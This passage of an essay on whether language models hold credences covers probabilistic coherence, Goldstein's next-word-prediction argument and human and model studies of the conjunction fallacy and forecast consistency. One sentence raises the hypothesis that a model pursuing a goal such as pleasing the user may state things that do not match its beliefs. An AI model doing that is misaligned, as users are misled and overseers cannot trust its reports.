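A low incoherence score is also easy to get. If someone rolled dice to assign a probability to each of a hundred claims about next year, a computer could replace the results with the nearest coherent set. The new numbers would satisfy every axiom but still wouldn't express anyone's opinion about next year. The same correction would turn the model's 70/50 into 60/40, and if the first pair expressed no credences, it is hard to see how the correction could make the second pair express any.

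Dragonevskiy applied a correction of this kind to the answers of a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B. Accuracy rose from 52.7% to 61.2% on pairs of claims and their negations, but fell from 50.0% to 46.8% on pairs of paraphrases, where making two poor guesses agree tended to move them further from the truth.

Training a model to be coherent can go wrong in a similar way. When Dragonevskiy trained the same model on factual questions and penalised it for any profit an opponent could guarantee, the median violation of the negation rule fell from 0.237 to 0.003. But in two of the four runs, the model's accuracy on chains of comparisons dropped to chance. Some of its probabilities had settled at 0.5, and others were extreme and consistent with one another but unrelated to the truth. Adding a Brier penalty on claims whose truth was known prevented the collapse in eight of ten further runs.

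A model that answers 50% to everything would fail a fuller test of coherence, because its probabilities for three mutually exclusive alternatives would total 150%, but a dogmatic forecaster who is certain that every stock will rise by exactly 150% would pass any such test. High confidence may account for some of the good coherence scores in Dragonevskiy's experiments, where Qwen2.5-7B combined near-zero incoherence with near-total confidence on most items. SmolLM3-3B, by contrast, was more confident about real things than about invented ones, which is better evidence of something like belief than its incoherence score is.

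A consistent flat-earther is as safe from Dutch books as the corrected dice rolls. He does have credences, though very bad ones. If he sees a photograph of the Earth from space, he will become more suspicious of the space agency, whereas the numbers from the dice will not change.

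## Whether next-word prediction guarantees incoherence

If credences need only be roughly coherent, better training might make a language model coherent enough to have them. Goldstein argues that no amount of training will make such a model fully coherent, because it answers by predicting the next word. He also thinks incoherence that arises this way is a reason to doubt that the model has beliefs at all.

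### Two assumptions about an ideal model

A model's output depends on both its token probabilities and how the software chooses tokens from them. The software can pick the most likely token every time, which Goldstein calls greedy selection, or draw a token at random according to the probabilities. He applies his argument to both methods.

Goldstein first assumes that an ideally rational model's token probabilities would be consistent with the meaning of its prompts. For example, the probability of "yes" after "Is A true?" would equal the probability of "no" after "Is A not true?". He calls this *semantic coherence* and acknowledges that real models can lack it. A model trained on the sentence "Valentina Tereshkova was the first woman to travel to space" may be unable to answer "Who was the first woman to travel to space?". He wants to know what incoherence would remain in a model without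 such faults.

The second assumption is that the model is uncertain which probability to write. Its token probabilities behave like a mixture of several complete and coherent sets of probabilities, each with a weight below one half. Goldstein expects this because training text contains varied answers to most questions and training usually penalises extreme predictions.

### Three coherent hypotheses, three incoherent answers

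In his main example, A and B cannot both be true, and the model's answers come from three hypotheses about how likely they are.

| | Weight | A | B | A or B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First hypothesis | 0.4 | 30% | 40% | 70% |
| Second hypothesis | 0.3 | 10% | 20% | 30% |
| Third hypothesis | 0.3 | 20% | 10% | 30% |
| Likeliest answer | | 30% | 40% | 30% |
| Weighted average | | 21% | 25% | 46% |

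Each hypothesis is coherent. The three hypotheses give different answers for A, so "30%" is the most likely token, with a probability of 0.4. Likewise, "40%" is the most likely token for B. But the second and third hypotheses give the same answer for "A or B", and their combined weight of 0.6 makes "30%" more likely than "70%". A model that picks the most likely answer therefore outputs 30% for A, 40% for B and 30% for "A or B", which even gives B a higher probability than "A or B".

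Goldstein then turns the answers into bets. He tells the model that it is in a casino and asks for the price at which it would be indifferent between buying and selling a bet that pays 100 dollars. The model's prices are 30 dollars for A, 40 for B and 30 for "A or B". At these prices, it buys the first two bets for 70 dollars and sells the third for 30. The payouts cancel whatever happens, so it always loses 40 dollars. This loss corresponds to an arbitrage profit of about 0.133, compared with 0.10 for the 70/50 pair.

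The result depends on the second and third hypotheses agreeing about "A or B". If the third gave B 15% instead of 10%, it would give "A or B" 35%, and the model's answers would be a coherent 30%, 40% and 70%. Goldstein accepts that his argument needs a rich enough set of claims, and a model that can discuss almost anything probably has one. But the argument doesn't show that the incoherence must be large. Suppose the three hypotheses had the same weights as before but gave A, B and "A or B" probabilities of 30/40/70, 28/41/69 and 31/38/69. The model would answer 30%, 40% and 69%, and lose one dollar.

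The argument does not explain the 70/50 pair about the bill. A coherent hypothesis that gives the bill a 70% chance of passing gives it a 30% chance of failing. So if the token probabilities respect meaning, the model is exactly as likely to answer "30%" when asked whether the bill will fail as it is to answer "70%" when asked whether it will pass. Greedy selection then always yields a pair that adds up to 100%, unless two answers tie. Random selection could produce 70% and 50% once, but the average answers over many reruns would still add up to 100%. A model that *keeps* giving 70% and 50% must violate Goldstein's first assumption.

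Real models do seem to violate the rules of probability. Zhu and Griffiths (2024), in *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models*, collected repeated judgments from models and found systematic deviations from those rules. If token probabilities respected meaning, random draws from them would give errors that cancel out. So at least some of the observed incoherence has a different source from the one Goldstein describes, and better training might remove it even if the incoherence he describes remains.

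### Does a better explanation rule out belief?

Goldstein allows that a system can have beliefs despite some incoherence. He imagines an organism that acts on its beliefs and desires 95% of the time and chooses at random otherwise. No theory of its behaviour would be better than "it mostly pursues what it wants, given what it believes", so an interpretationist should say that it has beliefs. He thinks something similar is true of people and their biases.

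In his view, language models are different because we have a better theory of what they do, which is that they produce words according to their token probabilities. This theory predicts their incoherent answers as well as their coherent ones. Attributing beliefs and desires to the models then explains nothing further, so interpretationists have reason to doubt that models have any.

One difficulty is that a more basic explanation need not replace a less basic one. *LLMs are Not Just Next Token Predictors* (2024), which criticises the general idea rather than Goldstein's version of it, points out that one could go further and say that models are only number crunchers, not even next-word predictors. The number-crunching theory would also predict every output, including incoherent ones, yet nobody concludes from it that models do not predict words.

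We also can't use Goldstein's theory to predict anything until we know the token probabilities. He says that these follow laws of their own, which is plausible. But his first assumption is that the probabilities of "yes" and "no" across thousands of differently worded prompts all reflect one underlying view of which claims are true. To predict how such a model would answer a question about an unfamiliar bill, we would try to infer that view from its other answers. This is very close to what an interpreter does when attributing beliefs. Goldstein separately objects that nothing in the model combines this view with desires to produce action, but that objection would also apply to a perfectly coherent model.

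He also leaves open how often models would be incoherent. He suggests that, for philosophers who identify belief with a broad pattern of dispositions, it might be enough for models to be coherent as often as humans are. This is a sensible standard, and an argument that some incoherence is inevitable cannot show that models will fall short of it, because humans are not fully coherent either.

### Averages that add up

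The bottom row of the table weakens the inference from incoherent answers to an incoherent state. Goldstein calculates these averages to show what a rational person would believe if unsure which hypothesis gave the objective chances. That person would be 21% confident in A, 25% confident in B and 46% confident in "A or B", so the first two figures sum to the third. But these figures are also the averages of the model's own token distributions. Anyone could estimate them by asking the model each question many times, sampling its replies at random, and averaging them.

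The averages are coherent because adding and averaging give the same result in either order. Under each of the three hypotheses, the figure for "A or B" is the sum of the other two, so the same holds for the averages. Picking the most common answer does not always preserve this sum. If four of ten forecasters hold the first hypothesis, three the second and three the third, a newspaper that prints the most popular answer to each question will print 30%, 40% and 30%, even though every forecaster is coherent.

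Goldstein says that random selection makes a model even less coherent, because it may answer the same question differently on different occasions. In his example, though, greedy selection always produces an incoherent set of three answers, while three independent random draws are coherent about 17% of the time.

So incoherent answers can come from a state that has a coherent summary, but that summary need not be a credence. The ten forecasters also have an average opinion, though possibly nobody holds it. If 21% is the model's credence in A, the model should act as if A is 21% likely, and under greedy selection it doesn't. Suppose someone offers the model a bet on A at various prices and it answers "yes" or "no". Two hypotheses with a combined weight of 0.6 put A at 20% or less, so the model turns down the bet at any price above 20 dollars. Someone 21% confident of A would accept it at 20.50.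 By the same reasoning, the model's cut-off is 20 dollars for B and 30 for "A or B", so an opponent could still make a certain profit of 10 dollars from it. The averages show that coherent credences could be constructed from the model's state, but Goldstein is right that such a model does not act on them.

### What the uncertainty is about

Goldstein describes the model as treating the first hypothesis as 0.4 likely, as if it were unsure about the chances. But a token probability of 0.4 for "30%" might instead be a forecast that 40% of writers would put "30%" there. Or it might resemble the hesitation of someone who is fairly confident but can't decide between saying "70%" and "75%". That person has a single degree of confidence and several acceptable ways to report it.

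The sure loss follows from the token probabilities on any of these readings, but the readings affect the comparison with a rational person. Someone unsure about chances ought to average them, whereas a model that forecasts other people's answers may have no opinions about A to average.

Even someone who really is unsure about a probability can have a credence that differs from every value they think it could have. In a version of Amy's case that Lennertz takes from Konek, a mathematician tells her that her package arrived if and only if a certain mathematical claim is true, and she can't tell whether it is. She knows that the probability of delivery given her evidence is either 0% or 100%, but she might still reasonably be about 50% confident that the package arrived. If she had to write down the most likely value of that probability, she would write 0% or 100%, and either would badly misreport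 her confidence. Greedy selection could misreport a model's credence in the same way.

### Can a model be sure which number to write?

Greedy selection becomes coherent once one hypothesis has more than half the weight, because that hypothesis then determines every answer. Random selection would still need near-certainty in one hypothesis. Goldstein considers a model that forms its averages in an early layer and then puts nearly all its token probability on "21%". He replies that this is conceivable but goes against the spirit of next-word prediction, which rewards a varied distribution over answers.

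This is a good reply for a model that has only learned to predict text. Goldstein treats later training as irrelevant, but it can reward something other than predicting text. Suppose developers apply the Brier score to a model's stated probabilities, and the weights in the table are right. Always writing "21%" for A then has an expected penalty of 0.166, compared with 0.174 for always writing "30%". Mixing the three original answers also does worse than "21%". This training would push the model towards 21%, 25% and 46%, which are coherent and respect the meaning of the questions. The model would still produce one token at a time, so the obstacle to coherence in Goldstein's example is the goal of imitating varied text rather than the fact that the model outputs a distribution over next words.

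Models that reason before answering fit his assumptions even less well. Such a model could write out the three hypotheses, compute their weighted average as a person might, and get 21%, which it would then almost certainly give as its answer. The greedy version of the argument also depends on the final answer being the likeliest overall, and picking the likeliest token at every step of a long chain of reasoning does not guarantee that.

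Random selection still causes trouble because the model's reasoning can differ between conversations. Smolin and Wilder (2026) report in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* that the reasoning text accounts for about half the variation in the probabilities that models state for a given case. Probabilities stated in separate conversations will therefore often conflict, but how badly depends on how well the model reasons.

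### Coherence within one conversation

Goldstein's argument also requires a fresh conversation for each question, because within one conversation the model can read its earlier answers. He writes that if it has said 30% for A and 40% for B, and is certain of the probability axioms, the only possible continuation for "A or B" is 70%. He thereby concedes that a next-word predictor can be certain which probability comes next. Because earlier answers can constrain later ones, he distinguishes the agent of the model from the agent of the context, which can be coherent.

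In his example, that agent's opinions would depend on the order of the questions. If the user asks about A first, the model gives 30%, which fits only the first hypothesis, so it then gives 40% for B and 70% for "A or B". If the user asks about "A or B" first, the model gives 30%, which rules out the first hypothesis, so it must then give 10% to one of A and B and 20% to the other. Both conversations are coherent, but the model gives A a different probability in each, despite receiving no evidence about A in either.

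Goldstein raises a related doubt about a person whose bets are coherent only when they remember their earlier bets. Either the first bet gives this person coherent beliefs, or their beliefs remain incoherent and the memory overrides them. The second description seems more accurate in the example of the bill. A conversation that opens with the positive question yields 70%, and then 30% for the negation, but the same conversation would have yielded 50% for the negation if it had opened with the negative question. The supposed believer is therefore disposed to give incoherent answers even before its first answer, so assigning credences to conversations does not remove the incoherence.

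The conversation may have no credence about the bill until the question comes up, just as people sometimes form opinions on the spot. But someone who always formed a different opinion when the question contained a "not" would still have the fault Ramsey complained of, even if they stuck to their first answer afterwards.

### Model, conversation or persona

Goldstein's manuscript appears to have no published reply and no later version, but his more recent work gives conversations a larger role. Beckmann and Butlin (2026), in *Where is the Mind?*, report that he and Harvey Lederman attribute beliefs and desires to individual instances (the model as it runs in one conversation) because doing so often predicts behaviour well, but deny that such attributions work for the model as a whole. Goldstein and Levinstein (2026), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, call the instability of outputs across prompts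 potentially the most serious threat to the idea that models have beliefs. They suggest that each session may produce a separate agent, or that a stable goal, such as pleasing the user, may lead the model to produce outputs that don't match its beliefs, but they leave the question open.

The argument for attributing credences to the model, rather than to individual conversations, is that most of the information any conversation uses about Paris or parliaments is stored in the model's weights, which all conversations share. Smolin and Wilder also found that the answers from one line of reasoning help to predict those from another, which the shared weights would explain. The assent formula of Hofweber and colleagues likewise assigns credences to the model.

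But the weights stay the same when a user supplies new evidence. If one user shows the model a report that the bill has passed and another shows it a report that the bill has failed, the two conversations should end in opposite opinions, and it is hard to say which is the model's. Beckmann and Butlin describe Chalmers as rejecting the model for similar reasons, since it doesn't change during a conversation and behaves very differently from one context to another.

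The conversation does respond to evidence. *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models* (2025) defines a shift in belief as a change in what a model states or does after text has built up, whether through deliberate persuasion or ordinary reading. That text exists only in the conversation. Beckmann and Butlin add that the transcript is not all that connects the parts of a conversation, because at each step the model also draws on stored results of its earlier processing. In one case, a model about to write the second line of a rhyme had already activated a representation of "rabbit", the word that would end the line. They use this to argue against Jonathan Birch, who holds that too little connects one step to the next for any lasting subject to exist. Keeling and Street (2026) describe Birch's position as illusionism, the view that the characters we talk to are projections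 in the user's mind.

But a service may switch models halfway through a conversation. Chalmers, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, favours agents tied to the thread of a conversation, which can survive such a switch. Beckmann and Butlin think a switch brings in a new mind, because the new model has to reread the transcript and build its own representations. Their view seems better for credences. If one model gives a claim a probability of 70%, its replacement can subtract that from 100 and give a 30% probability that the claim is false. The two answers are coherent, but the second may not express the replacement's own confidence.

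One compromise uses Goldstein and Levinstein's distinction between lasting representations in the weights and temporary ones that prompts activate. The model might then have something like starting credences, which each conversation revises on new evidence. This allows credences to differ between conversations with different evidence, as they should. It does not justify the 70/50 pair, because no difference in evidence explains it.

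Personas offer another way to count believers. Beckmann and Butlin define them as stable profiles of behaviour with broadly coherent beliefs and values, such as the helpful assistant that developers train a model to be. They cite evidence that a model's internal marking of claims as true or false can change with the persona, which would make it odd to attribute one set of credences to the model across all its personas. They consider two ways of identifying minds with personas. If a mind is a persona within a single conversation, the 70% and the 50% come from two believers, who may each be coherent. If a mind is whatever produces that persona across all of a model's conversations, the two answers come from one believer, because the same assistant gave both, and that believer's credences are incoherent if it has any.

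## What human incoherence shows

It may be unclear whether two chats with a model involve one believer or two, but a person who answers two questions on the same sheet of paper is clearly one believer. Even then, people's answers are often incoherent, yet hardly anyone concludes that people have no degrees of belief.

### Linda the bank teller

The best-known evidence of human incoherence comes from Tversky and Kahneman (1983), in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*. They described a woman called Linda as an outspoken philosophy graduate who had cared deeply about social justice and joined anti-nuclear demonstrations. Participants ranked eight statements about her by probability, including "Linda is a bank teller" and "Linda is a bank teller and is active in the feminist movement." Every feminist bank teller is a bank teller, so the second statement cannot be more probable than the first.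 But in each of three groups, one of them made up of doctoral students in decision science, between 85% and 90% ranked the second higher, an error known as the *conjunction fallacy*.

Tversky and Kahneman attribute the error to people judging how probable a description is by how well it fits the person. Average rankings of the statements by probability and by resemblance to Linda had a correlation of 0.98. When they dropped the character sketch and called her only a "31-year-old woman", almost nobody made the error.

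They also tried to make the error as hard to commit as they could, with mixed success.

| Task | Share who made the error |
|---|---|
| Pick the more probable of the two statements (142 students) | 85% |
| Rate both, with "whether or not she is active in the feminist movement" added to the shorter one (75 students) | 57% |
| Choose which of the two to bet on for $10 (60 students) | 56% |
| Rate both, after several statistics courses (64 graduate students) | 36% |

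Expertise in the subject did not help, and neither did money. Practising physicians ranked an unlikely symptom paired with a likely one as more probable than the unlikely symptom alone in 91% of cases. In another experiment, students chose a sequence of colours and won $25 if it came up in 20 rolls of a die with four green faces and two red ones. The sequence GRGRRR contains RGRRR, so RGRRR comes up whenever GRGRRR does, yet 65% of those playing for real money bet on GRGRRR.

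### How much of the effect is misunderstanding?

Participants may have answered a different question from the one the researchers intended. Hertwig and Gigerenzer (1999), in *The 'Conjunction Fallacy' Revisited*, point out that "probable" can mean plausible or conceivable in everyday speech, and that Linda's character sketch would be irrelevant if the question were purely mathematical. They asked 18 students in Munich to explain the word, as used in the Linda problem, to an imaginary non-native speaker. Only 7 of the 39 explanations were mathematical, and 12 of the 15 students who made the conjunction error gave no mathematical explanation. In another experiment, they first asked how good an example of a bank teller Linda was, which made the sketch relevant. The error rate fell from 88% to 59%, and from 82% to 27% among people who were thinking aloud.

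Asking for numbers of people instead of probabilities can reduce the error even more. Tversky and Kahneman asked respondents what percentage of men in a health survey had had a heart attack, and what percentage were over 55 *and* had had one. Sixty-five percent of respondents gave a higher figure for the second group. When the question was how many of 100 men fitted each description, only 25% made the error, and this fell to 11% when respondents also estimated how many were over 55. Hertwig and Gigerenzer asked 20 people about 200 women like Linda, and none made the error.

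Hertwig and Kahneman then tested their disagreement together, with Barbara Mellers as arbiter, in *Do Frequency Representations Eliminate Conjunction Effects?* (Mellers, Hertwig and Kahneman, 2001). Hertwig suspected that some people read "bank tellers and feminists" as the tellers plus the feminists, so he proposed clearer wordings, such as "bank tellers and are feminists". When the test included unrelated filler questions, asking for frequencies did not remove the effect with any wording, but the effect disappeared with Hertwig's wordings once the fillers were taken out.

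A larger replication did not support this. Chandrashekar, Cheng and colleagues (2021), in *Frequency estimation and semantic ambiguity do not eliminate conjunction bias*, left out the fillers and asked 1,032 people about 100 people like Linda. The average estimate was 9.9 for bank tellers, 18.8 for "bank tellers and feminists" and 19.6 for "bank tellers and are feminists". The effect did not appear for James, the rebellious son of artists, where the averages were 18.4 for Republicans and 15.2 for Republicans and artists.

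Each participant in that study gave only one of the estimates for Linda, so no individual gave incoherent answers. The result is still evidence about individuals. If everyone had been disposed to estimate at least as many bank tellers as feminist bank tellers, the averages of randomly assigned groups should have shown the same pattern. Researchers can use the same reasoning to test one language model across separate chats.

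Misunderstanding probably explains a good part of the Linda result. It does not explain the bets on the die, because the instructions never mentioned probability and the coloured sequences contained no "and" that people could misread. So the conjunction fallacy is real, but its size depends heavily on the question.

### Coherent beliefs, incoherent answers

Even a genuine error in someone's answers may not be an error in their underlying beliefs. Zhu and Griffiths describe two models of human judgment in which people start with coherent probabilities but lose that coherence when they produce an answer.

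In 2014, Costello and Watts proposed a model in which someone judging a probability recalls relevant instances and counts how many fit, but misreads some of them. If the person misreads each instance with probability d, their average judgment for an event with underlying probability p is (1 − 2d)p + d. On average, people would therefore overestimate low probabilities and underestimate high ones.

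The other is the Bayesian sampler, which Zhu, Sanborn and Chater proposed in 2020. Here people count their samples correctly but don't take a small sample at face value. They combine it with a prior expectation that pulls the answer towards 50%. If θ is the underlying probability, N the number of samples and β the strength of the prior, then

average judgment = N/(N + 2β) × θ + β/(N + 2β)

Suppose someone's underlying probabilities are 10% for Linda being a bank teller and 9% for her being a feminist bank teller, and that β is 1. With eight samples, the average judgment for "bank teller" is 0.8 × 0.10 + 0.1, or 18%. The sampler assumes that people draw fewer samples for conjunctions, which are harder to think about. With two samples, the average for "feminist bank teller" is 0.5 × 0.09 + 0.25, or 29.5%. The person commits the conjunction fallacy even though the underlying probabilities are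 coherent. If both questions got eight samples, the averages would be in the right order, at 18% and 17.2%, but the person would still rate the conjunction higher about 29% of the time by chance.

The two formulas are identical when d = β/(N + 2β), so average judgments alone cannot show which model is right. Neither model fits the 70/50 pair well if those are a language model's average answers. Both models pull answers towards 50% but never past it, so if the average answer for the bill passing is 70%, the underlying probability is at least 70% for passing and at most 30% for failing. For the answer about failing to average 50%, the sampler would have to draw no samples when the question contains a "not".

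### The parity argument

These findings suggest an argument from parity. People give incoherent probabilities and still have credences, so incoherent answers cannot by themselves show that a language model has none. One incoherent person is enough to refute the claim that credences must be fully coherent. If credences need only be approximately coherent, the argument also requires that models be no more incoherent than people.

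A defender of the disqualifying argument might reply that only people's answers are incoherent, not their credences. People may have misunderstood "probable", or sampling may have distorted their reports of coherent credences. But the numbers a model writes might also be inaccurate reports of coherent credences, and it would be unfair to interpret people charitably and models literally.

We attribute credences to people because they carry umbrellas, hedge their promises and worry about test results, not because of the numbers they write on questionnaires. The fact that people are incoherent too removes one objection to crediting a model with degrees of belief, but it doesn't provide this kind of evidence that the model has them.

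### Noise, bias and normal working

Goldstein would reply that the source of the incoherence matters. Beliefs and desires mostly explain how people behave, and incoherence arises when either many small disturbances or a few specific biases interfere. A model's incoherent answers, however, come from its token probabilities, just as its coherent ones do.

Tversky and Kahneman hold that the same mental processes produce correct and incorrect judgments, and that the evidence does not support a model of people as having coherent beliefs plus error. Judging by resemblance often works, because common things tend to be typical. Someone who judges Linda this way is using their normal method in a case designed to make it fail. Tversky and Kahneman suspected that the incoherence was "more than skin deep", and disagreed with the statistician Dennis Lindley's suggestion that "inside every incoherent person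 there is a coherent one trying to get out".

More recent data give them some support. *Divergent patterns of probabilistic reasoning in humans and GPT-5* (Imannezhad, Pothos and Wills, 2026) analysed the judgments of 553 Americans about which states Donald Trump and Joe Biden would win in the 2020 election. For any two states there are four possible combinations of winners, and their probabilities should total 100%. People's totals were off by 125 percentage points on average. Someone who answered 50% to all four questions would be off by only 100, which is also the largest average error the Bayesian sampler allows if all four questions get samples of the same size. So unless people misread many of the questions, small samples from coherent beliefs cannot fully explain these errors.

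If Costello and Watts are right about people, human errors are the sort of interference Goldstein has in mind, but if Tversky and Kahneman are right, many of them are not. It would be strange if we couldn't know whether people have credences until psychologists settled this.

Goldstein could count judgment by resemblance as one of his specific biases, even though it is common, but then it is hard to exclude models. In his own example, three coherent hypotheses generate the token probabilities, and the incoherence arises only when the software picks the most likely answer to each question. That looks very much like a coherent state plus one specific mechanism that distorts its expression.

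### Older models and the human pattern

Zhu and Griffiths compared models with people in 2024, using GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and two sizes of Llama 2. They asked for the probabilities of 24 pairs of events in separate prompts, such as rain and cold on a random day in England, and combined the answers into sums that should equal zero. One such sum is

P(A) + P(B and not A) − P(A or B)

The Bayesian sampler adds β/(N + 2β) to every judgment, so the additions cancel only when a sum has as many plus terms as minus terms. The sum above has one extra plus term, so with eight samples and β = 1 it would average 0.1, not zero. With two extra plus terms, a sum would average 0.2. Human judgments show this pattern, and so did those of all four language models, though the larger models deviated less.

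The models also resembled people in how much their answers varied. Over five repetitions of the same prompt, answers varied most when they averaged near 50% and least near 0% or 100%. The sampler also predicts this. In the same example, answers would typically differ from their average by about 14 percentage points when the underlying probability is 50%, and by about 8.5 when it is 10%.

Zhu and Griffiths suggest that next-word prediction may involve something like the sampler's inference, but they acknowledge that their data do not favour this account over Costello and Watts's model. Other processes could also easily produce the resemblance. As they note, a system that answered 50% to everything would deviate from zero in a similar pattern. The link between the average answer and the variation among answers is partly arithmetic, since answers that average 2% on a scale starting at 0% cannot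 vary much.

### GPT-5 and the election questions

Imannezhad and colleagues gave GPT-5 the same 78 election questions that people had answered. They ran it 553 times, each time telling it to answer as a person with the age, sex, education and home state of one of the human participants.

| | People | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Conjunction judgments with an error | 58.5% | 18.8% |
| "Or" judgments lower than one of their parts | 57.5% | 18.7% |
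| Average gap between 1 and the total for the two candidates in a state | 0.248 | 0.00004 |
| Correlation between a participant's "and" and "or" errors | 0.03 | 0.97 |

The 70/50 pair is off by 0.2, slightly less than the human average in the third row. On that measure, a threshold strict enough to disqualify the model's outputs about the bill as credences would also disqualify many of these people's answers.

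The test's format made it easier for GPT-5 to get its nearly perfect score on the same row. The questions about single states came first, and the model could see its last seven answers, so it could often subtract an earlier answer from 100. By the time it reached most of the conjunctions, it could no longer see its answers about single states, and it made more errors. In Li and colleagues' test, which used separate prompts, another model did much worse. Still, people did far worse than GPT-5 even though they could see their own answers about single states. On these questions, GPT-5 more than met Goldstein's suggested standard of being coherent as often as humans are.

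Imannezhad and colleagues take the correlation of 0.97 as a sign that one mechanism produces both kinds of error in GPT-5, though they caution that it may be an artefact of how few errors there were. A simpler possible explanation is that the model keeps the probabilities of a statement and its negation adding up to 100%. If we ignore other candidates, "Trump wins Ohio or Michigan" is the negation of "Biden wins both", and "Trump wins Ohio" is the negation of "Biden wins Ohio". A model that rated "Trump wins Ohio or Michigan" below "Trump wins Ohio" would then also have to rate "Biden wins both" above "Biden wins Ohio". Every "or" error would bring an "and" error of the same size, which would also explain why the two rates are almost equal. The correlation would follow from this consistency and would be little evidence of how the model forms its judgments.

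Human-like errors are weak evidence of human-like states. A model trained on human writing could reproduce the conjunction fallacy because people commit it in print. It could also avoid the fallacy because it recognises the Linda problem, which appears in many textbooks. Errors unlike ours are also weak evidence that a model lacks credences. An accountant who checks every sum makes fewer mistakes than most people, and different ones, but still has credences.

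## Tests of the probabilities that language models give

Zhu and Griffiths found human-like incoherence in models that are now old, and GPT-5 was far more coherent than people on the election questions. We can't tell from either result how incoherent current models are in general, or whether they all fail for the same reason. Most researchers who study this ask models to state probabilities in separate conversations, though a few read token probabilities.

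Later studies followed the approach of two from 2025. According to Li and colleagues, Freedman and Toni tested whether models' stated probabilities and token probabilities follow the rules for negation and entailment. In *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka and colleagues compared models' forecasts of logically related events. Andrews and Sarkar report that they could improve incoherent forecasts, on average across the events, however the events turned out, and that the more consistent forecasters were more accurate.

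### A hundred stock-days

For their own test, Andrews and Sarkar picked 100 combinations of a stock and a trading day from late 2025. They showed each of 15 models the stock's returns over the previous 60 days, in units of their standard deviation and without the company's name. The next day's return could fall in any of four ranges: below −1, from −1 to 0, from 0 to 1, and 1 or above. These ranges combine into 14 events that are neither certain nor impossible, such as "between −1 and 1". Each model gave the probability of each event, to four decimal places, in a separate session where it could not see its other answers.

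None of the models was coherent. Their average arbitrage profit, which is what an opponent could guarantee per unit staked, ranged from 0.002 for OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B to 0.199 for Mistral Small 3.2. The 70/50 pair scores 0.10, about halfway between the two. Even GPT-OSS-120B allowed a profit of at least 0.001 on 48 of the 100 stock-days and at least 0.01 on six. Rounding could account for a profit of no more than 0.00005.

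Accuracy varied much less, with average Brier scores between 0.197 and 0.216. One likely reason is that tomorrow's return is very hard to predict. If returns followed a bell curve, a forecaster who gave the four ranges 16%, 34%, 34% and 16% for every stock would score about 0.205 on average, in the middle of the models' range. Incoherence also has only a small effect on the Brier score. If the probabilities of one event and its negation totalled 140% and the other 12 probabilities were coherent, the arbitrage profit would be 0.20, but correcting the pair would improve the average Brier score by less than 0.006. The two measures still ranked the models in much the same order, with a correlation of 0.91.

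Some of the incoherence may come from miscounting. The incoherent stock forecasts discussed earlier, 0.4000 and 0.3833 for the two narrow ranges and 0.8167 for the wide one, equal 24/60, 23/60 and 49/60 to four decimal places. The model seems to have counted how many of the 60 displayed returns fell in each range and miscounted at least once, since 24 and 23 add up to 47, not 49.

Counting might also explain why GPT-OSS-120B's answers varied so little. Andrews and Sarkar asked it each question five times, and it gave the same answer every time to 95% of the questions, even though the software was drawing tokens at random. Random variation is therefore not the main cause of its incoherence, and averaging the five answers reduced the arbitrage profit only slightly.

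### Linked events and stray remarks

Andrews and Sarkar used GPT-OSS-120B to study what increases or reduces incoherence. When they showed the model two stocks at once and added 16 questions about combinations of the two returns, the arbitrage profit rose by 0.0024, more than the model's entire score in the original test.

That comparison is not quite fair, because adding questions can only raise the profit, so they also compared sets of eight events. Every set contained the four ranges for stock A and four combinations of a range for A with a range for B. In the linked sets, the combinations covered every way for A to fall in one particular range, so their probabilities had to add up to the probability of that range. In the dispersed sets, each combination involved a different range for A, so this equation did not apply. The profit was about 0.001 higher for the linked sets, and a similar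 comparison across two days gave a difference of about 0.002. The model evidently did not satisfy the extra equation when it answered each question alone.

Irrelevant remarks had a much larger effect. Andrews and Sarkar preceded the question with a note from the person requesting the forecast, such as "I had coffee this morning, by the way" or "My phone battery is at 70%, by the way". Most of the seven notes raised the arbitrage profit, some of them about tenfold. Two of the largest increases came from a note expressing optimism about the stock and one saying that the requester's gut feeling was around 70%.

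The gut feeling is a poor test of coherence because it gives the model different evidence in different sessions. In one session the requester has a hunch that an event is 70% likely, and in another that its negation is 70% likely. A coherent forecaster who gave each hunch a little weight could give the event and its negation probabilities that add up to more than 100%. Coffee and phone batteries are not evidence about the stock, so if they change the model's forecasts, the change can't be explained this way.

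Relevant information did not reliably reduce incoherence either. Incoherence fell when the prompt listed how many past returns lay in each range, but it rose when the model was instructed to count them itself and then apply its judgment. One possible reason is that adjusting each event's probability separately can make the probabilities inconsistent, even if the counts are consistent. Naming the company raised incoherence a little, and adding a news headline raised it much more.

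### Asking about everything at once

The incoherence almost disappeared when Andrews and Sarkar asked GPT-OSS-120B about all 14 events in one query, and what remained was about the size one would expect from rounding. Asking about an event together with its negation also reduced incoherence, but pairing less closely related events increased it. The model can apparently do the necessary arithmetic when the query includes all the related events, but it does not do it when the query includes only one.

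Asking related questions together does not make every system's probabilities more coherent. Li and colleagues tested Jev, a commercial model that returns probabilities for declared questions instead of writing text. They sent it ten related questions, first in separate requests and then in a single one. In both cases, the sum of its probabilities for a statement and its negation differed from 1 by 0.064 on average. Jev seems not to use one answer to work out another, whereas GPT-OSS-120B can reason about the whole list and take its earlier answers into account as it writes the later ones.

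This matters for users as well as for the argument about credences, because people rarely ask about an event, its negation and twelve related events in one message. Someone who asks only about the event they care about will get a probability that is less coherent with the model's other answers.

### Negation

Li and colleagues tested Qwen3.8-27B on 160 short texts, each with three possible labels. The model's token probabilities broke the negation rule by more than its stated probabilities did, and the two methods erred in opposite directions.

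| | Average total for a statement and its negation | Above 50% for both | Below 50% for both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B, token probabilities | 74% | 4 of 480 pairs | 196 of 480 pairs |
| Qwen3.8-27B, stated probabilities | 105% | 47 of 480 pairs | 10 of 480 pairs |
| Jev | 105% | 31 of 480 pairs | 1 of 480 pairs |

The model's token probabilities were often low for a label applying without being high for it not applying. For the label "entailment", which means that one sentence follows from another, the averages were 11% for applying and 42% for not applying.

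Jev was more coherent when its answers were confident. Its average error fell from 0.142 when its first answer was between 30% and 70% to 0.018 when it was at most 10% or at least 90%. This might be expected, since a confident answer leaves less doubt to distribute inconsistently. But the corresponding errors for Qwen3.8-27B's token probabilities were 0.296 and 0.272, so uncertainty about hard cases does not fully explain that model's incoherence.

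Li and colleagues also asked whether the label was "either" of the other two, which is equivalent to asking whether it was not the first. The token probabilities were too low for this wording too, and by a larger amount, so the word "not" is not the whole problem. The model seems to have difficulty with statements about everything except one option. They ran the model with its reasoning mode off, and they caution that larger models or models that reason first may do better.

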